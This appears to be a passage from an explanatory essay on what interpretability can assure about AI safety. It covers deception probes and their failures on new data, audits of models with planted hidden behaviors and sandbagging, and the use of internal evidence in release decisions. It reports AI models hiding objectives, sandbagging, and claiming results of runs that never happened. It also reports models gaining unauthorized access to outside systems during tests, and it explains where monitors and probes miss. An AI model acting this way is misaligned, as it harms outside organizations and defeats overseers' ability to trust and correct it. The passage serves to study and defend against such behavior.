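Random selection did better than every locating method in both models. To find out whether the methods had chosen the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues taught models new facts by training only a random 10% of the vectors. They then tried unlearning in those vectors and in a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, they found no statistically significant difference between the two sets.

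This seems to conflict with the experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, in which editing the right weights helped. But Lee and colleagues measured how well a model forgot some answers while keeping others, and did not test whether retraining could bring the forgotten ones back. An edit in the wrong place may block an answer with as few side effects as one in the right place, but be easier to undo.

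The side effects of removing knowledge from a model may depend less on where the engineer edits than on how much that knowledge overlaps with the model's other knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this with selective gradient masking. They trained six models on Wikipedia and varied the share of training steps that used masking from 0 to 100%, so that biology was more separate from other subjects in some models than in others. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model, rather than deleting the biology parts, and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting.

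Two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to the models in which biology was most separate as to the ordinary model. With the third, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, a difference within the margin of error. Masking may also have changed other properties of the models, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of separation. It is still better evidence than earlier comparisons, which varied the data or the unlearning method but not the model.

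Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and environmental science than in subjects further from biology. These three fields overlap more with biology, and Wybitul and colleagues had also left them out of the text on which the unlearning methods were supposed to preserve performance. To remove deception, an engineer would likewise have to identify the abilities closest to it, such as writing fiction, keeping a secret and spotting a scam, and include them in what the model must keep.

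## What inspecting a model's insides can and cannot assure

A developer who has edited a model, or found nothing in it to edit, still has to decide whether to release it. An inspector who examines the model's weights and activations might report that a dangerous behavior is present, that it is active in the answer the model is writing, or that it is absent.

One clear example is enough to show that a behavior is present. If an inspector finds a prompt that makes the model sabotage a user's code, she has shown this without needing to know which components are responsible. Looking inside the model mainly helps her choose which prompts to try.

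An inspector who claims that a behavior is active now needs a detector that reads the model's activations as it runs, along with the detector's error rates on the kind of text the model is processing. The detector can miss some cases and still be useful.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous behavior means showing that no prompt it might receive would produce that behavior. Ruling out one mechanism isn't enough, because another might produce the same behavior. The inspector would need either a complete account of how the model works or a limit on what the parts she doesn't understand could do.

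### Adding up weak signals

A detector doesn't have to locate the cause of a behavior. The usual probe multiplies each number h in an activation vector by a weight w and adds up the results:

probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

A polygenic score has the same form, with x again the number of copies a person carries and β the estimated effect of each copy:

polygenic score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

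Geneticists estimate the effects from people whose height they know, and engineers fit the weights to answers they have labeled as honest or deceptive.

Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Suppose 1,000 numbers in the activation vector are each higher in deceptive answers by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, and otherwise vary independently. Each number alone has an AUROC of only 0.53. If each number's standard deviation is one unit, their sum is on average 100 units higher in deceptive answers, while the standard deviation of the sum is only about 32 units. The sum therefore has an AUROC of 0.987.

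A probe can detect a behavior that is spread over the whole vector. Because any set of weights defines a single direction, a successful probe is not evidence that the behavior has few causes.

Probes also take little compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that developers could run them on every prompt. His team had tested whether probes could recognize harmful requests in new kinds of jailbreak. The interviewer quoted a success rate of 99.9%, which Nanda called technically true but less impressive than it sounds. The probes detected harmful intent in the user's request, which is visible in the prompt, rather than harmful intent in the model. Nobody had yet tried hard to fool the probes.

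### Probes and scores on unfamiliar data

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built probes for strategic deception. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), their probe has an AUROC of 0.964 on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.3-70B.

Deception is presumably rare in ordinary use, so even a probe with a high AUROC can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and an engineer sets the alarm to go off on 1% of honest answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.964 would then catch about 59% of deceptive answers, while one with an AUROC of 0.706 would catch about 6%. Among a million answers of which 100 are deceptive, the better probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 59 true ones. A second, more intensive check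 could sort these out, so the probe would still be worth having.

The 0.706 comes from the best of five newer probes on the same role-playing scenarios. The researchers had trained these probes on pairs of identical answers, with a system prompt that told the model to be honest in one case and deceptive in the other. Three of the five probes scored perfectly on fresh pairs of this kind, and four of the five also scored above 0.95 on another dataset where only the context made an answer deceptive. The probes did much worse on the role-playing scenarios, where the deception lies in what the model writes. Model size may explain part of the gap between this result and Apollo's, because directions for truth seem to become clearer as models grow.

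Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied why probes fail on new data in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 on insider trading, 0.706 on a second dataset, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.869 on all three, so the activations contained the information needed, but the original probe had used the wrong part of it.

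They then described the activations using the 100 directions along which the training data varied most, and searched among these for the ones that helped on each new dataset. On average, 8 to 15 directions were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new data, but the search needed labeled examples of the new kind of deception. When a language model instead chose the directions that seemed to describe deception in general, its choices closed 78% of the gap on one insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging.

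A probe can even get truth and falsehood backward. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But one of them, trained on an unusual kind of lying, scored about 0.28 on a collection of other kinds of truth and falsehood. Probes trained on other kinds of data failed to detect sycophantic lies. They detected these lies better in models that had not yet had chat training, which suggests that this training changes how a model represents them. An inspector may therefore have to rebuild her probe whenever the developer retrains the model.

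*Rift* (2026) found the opposite in a small Qwen model, where a probe trained on lies about geography worked perfectly on lies about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template, which the probe may have detected.

Polygenic scores lose accuracy in a similar way. The one for height explains 40% of the variance among people of European ancestry but only about 10 to 20% among others. If height and the score are normally distributed, these shares can be turned into the chance that the taller of two people has the higher score, which is comparable to an AUROC:

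| Score | Pairs ranked correctly on familiar data | On unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Polygenic score for height | 72% | 60–65% |
| Probes in *Probing and Steering* | 95–100% | 72% at best |
| Probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Over 95% | 28% in one case |
| Probes by Yoo and Skapars | 87–95% | 61–87% |

The reasons are partly the same. A word or a tone can accompany deception in one dataset and not in another, just as a genetic marker can accompany a causal variant in only some populations. But the variants for height had similar effects across populations, while different kinds of deception may have different causes inside a model. If so, a probe for one kind would fail on another even if it had detected the true cause of the first.

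### The argument from parts

Engineers can only train a probe for a behavior they have examples of. Examining a model's components one by one cannot rule out unseen behaviors either. If such a behavior is spread across many components, each looks harmless, so an inspector who checks them separately will certify a model that still has the behavior.

Suppose a model sabotages its task when an internal signal reaches 1, and 2,000 neurons each add 0.001 to that signal. An inspector who ignores any neuron that adds less than 0.01 will flag none of them, although together they raise the signal to 2, twice the level needed.

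Inspectors can examine many components together, although the objection assumes they check each one separately. A probe combines thousands of weak signals, and Yang and colleagues measured the total effect of common genetic variants on height long before anyone could identify most of them. But Yang and colleagues had measured everyone's height, and a probe likewise needs labeled examples. Without examples of the behavior, an inspector doesn't know which of the countless possible combinations of signals to calculate.

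It also assumes that a spread-out behavior has no part that looks dangerous, but that depends on whether the parts are individual heads and neurons or directions in the model's activations. Refusal involves many heads and neurons, yet in the models tested so far, a few directions largely determine whether the model refuses direct requests for harmful help. An inspector could look for such directions, but she would need a list that included the right ones. A list made with autoencoders may miss some, because autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained.

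An inspection might miss a dangerous behavior even if it is concentrated in a few components. A model needs something like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature to write a convincing villain, so finding such a feature doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The attention head that seems to start refusals in Qwen3-8B would not stand out by its direct contribution to the output. An important component can look ordinary because its danger comes from how later components use it.

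The objection therefore holds against a certificate based on checking parts one at a time, almost regardless of how concentrated the behavior is. It has little force against a probe meant only to detect a known behavior.

### Whether deception has to leave a trace

One reply is that the most worrying behavior, competent deception over a long task, can't be just an accumulation of small tendencies. To deceive someone this way, a model has to keep track of what is true, what the other person believes and what it has already told them. Later steps depend on this information, so it should be available to them somewhere in the activations. Bad medical advice doesn't require this tracking and could come from thousands of unrelated tendencies.

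There is some evidence that concealed information leaves a trace. Researchers have recently begun to read a model's activations with natural language autoencoders. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such an autoencoder as a pair of models fine-tuned from copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation close to the original.

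*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried this on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. On text that was the same for every model, the descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions, and another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%. The text gave no clue to which secret a model was keeping, so this comparison answers the common objection that such tools may guess from the surrounding text instead of reading the activation.

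But a trace is useful only if an inspector recognizes it, and a model that keeps a secret for a good reason has to keep track of much of the same information as one that deceives. A model could also deceive without planning to. Training can teach it to answer badly whenever a prompt looks like a certain test, which requires recognizing the test but not thinking about anyone's beliefs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models to do badly on tests in roughly this way, and note that such models may have no clear internal concept of sandbagging.

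The reply also concerns what the model represents while it deceives, not what disposes it to deceive. An inspector could find a narrow trace during an act of deception even if the tendency to deceive came from millions of weights. And if the model doesn't deceive anyone during the inspection, there may be no trace to find.

### Hopes for a brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a "brain scan" for models that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and sets Anthropic the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also acknowledges that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might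 contain a billion or more concepts, so the known ones could be about 3% of the total.

A scan of a model that finds most problems could be very valuable and still not justify claiming that the model has none. Doctors use MRI scans similarly, to find a tumor or follow its treatment. A clear MRI scan makes disease less likely, but how much less depends on how often such scans miss it.

Nanda once hoped that researchers might understand nearly everything important in a model, but he told 80,000 Hours that this hadn't worked out. To guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, an inspector would have to argue that the parts she doesn't understand are too few to contain any deception, and he doesn't expect anyone to reach that point. He doubts that any other method can give a guarantee either, and would combine many imperfect ones.

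His main worry about proving absence is that models seem to have a long tail of messy heuristics and special cases alongside some clean structure. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but says he can't be sure. Whether a behavior has a narrow stage is a similar question, and so far researchers have good evidence for one only in refusal and, less completely, in misalignment they implanted themselves.

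Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should stop trying to explain models from the bottom up and start instead with the patterns of activity across a whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. They believe a system this complex won't reduce to a mechanism people can follow. Genetics gives them some support, since researchers could predict height from DNA long before they knew what most of the variants do. But geneticists can't easily correct these predictions for a new population without knowing which variants are causal. Engineers who don't know why a probe works have a similar problem, because they can't easily tell when it will stop working.

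### Audits of models with planted behaviors

Researchers can test inspection by hiding a behavior in a model and asking someone else to find it. In 2025 a group led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams, three of which found the objective. According to Nanda, a team that could use a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its one member in New York finished before the West Coast members started work.

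Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, because a single model can't show how often audits succeed. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behavior from chats that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. All 56 were then trained not to confess.

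The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if one of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with every tool:

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
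| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Finishing answers that a helper has begun | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of an earlier automatic audit | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, which explicitly penalized confessions, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

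For some behaviors, the internal tools made a large difference. In one of the easier models to audit, which was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone. It succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. But two tools that don't use activations succeeded 15 times. None of the internal tools helped the agent find models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

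The agent often failed to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was much easier than thinking of the right one. Agents more capable than Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest current model, might do better.

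These success rates may be too optimistic for behavior that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in models with planted medical biases, success depended heavily on the type of bias, with race the easiest to find and age the hardest. Success also rose with how often the model put its bias into words (a correlation of 0.79 for audits by chat), but inspecting a model's insides matters most when the model never mentions its bias.

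Audits can also raise false alarms, which *AuditBench* doesn't measure because every model in it has a hidden behavior. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared three normal models and two that underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find out which ones underperformed, without training the models. It flagged all three normal models and missed one of the two that underperformed, so it classified one of the five correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

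Probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the two sandbagging models, where chat alone had not revealed it. But they also gave false alarms, because the first team had taught some models odd habits, such as using double negatives. In a second round, the investigators could train the models. Training on a single worked example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, and the investigators still judged only two of the five models correctly. A developer can therefore remove this kind of sandbagging more easily than an inspector can prove that it was there. However, five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and adversaries built these models, unlike models whose flaws arise by accident.

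### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers already use internal evidence when they assess new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an AI investigator that read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder. The investigator looked for places where the model's activations seemed to contain something the model had not put into words.

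In one transcript, the model had written two strategies for a browser game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run code. The readouts at those words described a made-up experiment. In other transcripts, the model seemed to regard a situation as a fake test and took an unauthorized action anyway, or treated the user as having approved something the user had never mentioned.

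Anthropic concluded that the findings resembled those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. This is a reasonable reading of the examples, but they can't show that significant misalignment is absent. The investigator mostly read transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it explained known misbehavior and did not search for unknown kinds. Most of the transcripts also came from an early version of the model.

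The readouts can also be wrong. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed ways to reduce the number of false claims in the readouts, and found that training the autoencoders for longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks. A reader can check the claim in the browser-game example, because a model without tools can't have run anything, but a readout about a model's motives is much harder to check.

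Anthropic's overall rating seems to have depended more on behavior than on evidence from model internals. The company now puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low.

Four of the incidents involved Claude models that gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them by searching transcripts of the models' actions. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts in which models had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. It then scanned 481 million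 transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. The UK AI Security Institute later gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The earlier analysis had identified a real tendency, but a developer cannot tell from a readout of activations how often the model will act on it in a new setting.

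Internal evidence can also show that other tests are less informative than they look. In 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, the readouts linked a concrete choice by the model to its belief that it was being tested, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this belief changed the model's behavior. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the model would behave worse, better or the same outside a test. Suppressing representations of test awareness and repeating the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives at least a partial answer.

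### What a safety case can use

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. One of its main claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior in all contexts without the company knowing. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the current models' training, and an assessment of the models themselves. For misalignment limited to certain contexts, the company claims only that the expected harm is low.

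Several weak lines of evidence can make a strong case if they fail for different reasons. If four checks each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time and their failures are independent, all four will miss it about 0.8% of the time. But if one in ten dangerous models recognizes every check as a test and behaves well, at least 10% of dangerous models will pass, however many checks the developer adds. Internal evidence is most valuable in a safety case when it can fail for different reasons than behavioral tests do.

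A clean audit should change a developer's confidence by an amount that depends on how often similar audits succeed. If the chance of a hidden behavior was p before the audit, and the audit would find it with probability s, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p),

provided the audit never raises a false alarm. Starting from 10%, the results for three success rates in *AuditBench* are:

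| Success rate of the audit | Chance of a hidden behavior after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 86.6% (best tool, easiest models) | 1.5% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 4.5% |
| 22.2% (average of all tools, hardest models) | 8.0% |

The developer doesn't know which row applies, because nobody knows whether an unplanned behavior would be as easy to find as the planted ones. A cautious developer would base the safety case on the bottom row, where a clean audit changes very little.

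Monitoring a model while it runs requires a weaker claim, and the evidence for it is better. The claim is that the model is unlikely to do much harm before someone notices, which leaves open whether it tends to deceive. To support this claim, a developer could state how often a probe catches kinds of deception that were not in its training data, how many false alarms it raises, and what happens after an alarm.

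A developer can make the best case that a model lacks something when training kept it out from the start. After training with selective gradient masking, a small model took as long to relearn biology as a model that had never seen the biology articles. This evidence comes from how the developer trained the model and how it responds to retraining, so an inspector doesn't have to be able to recognize biology knowledge in the weights. No comparable test exists yet for a tendency to deceive.
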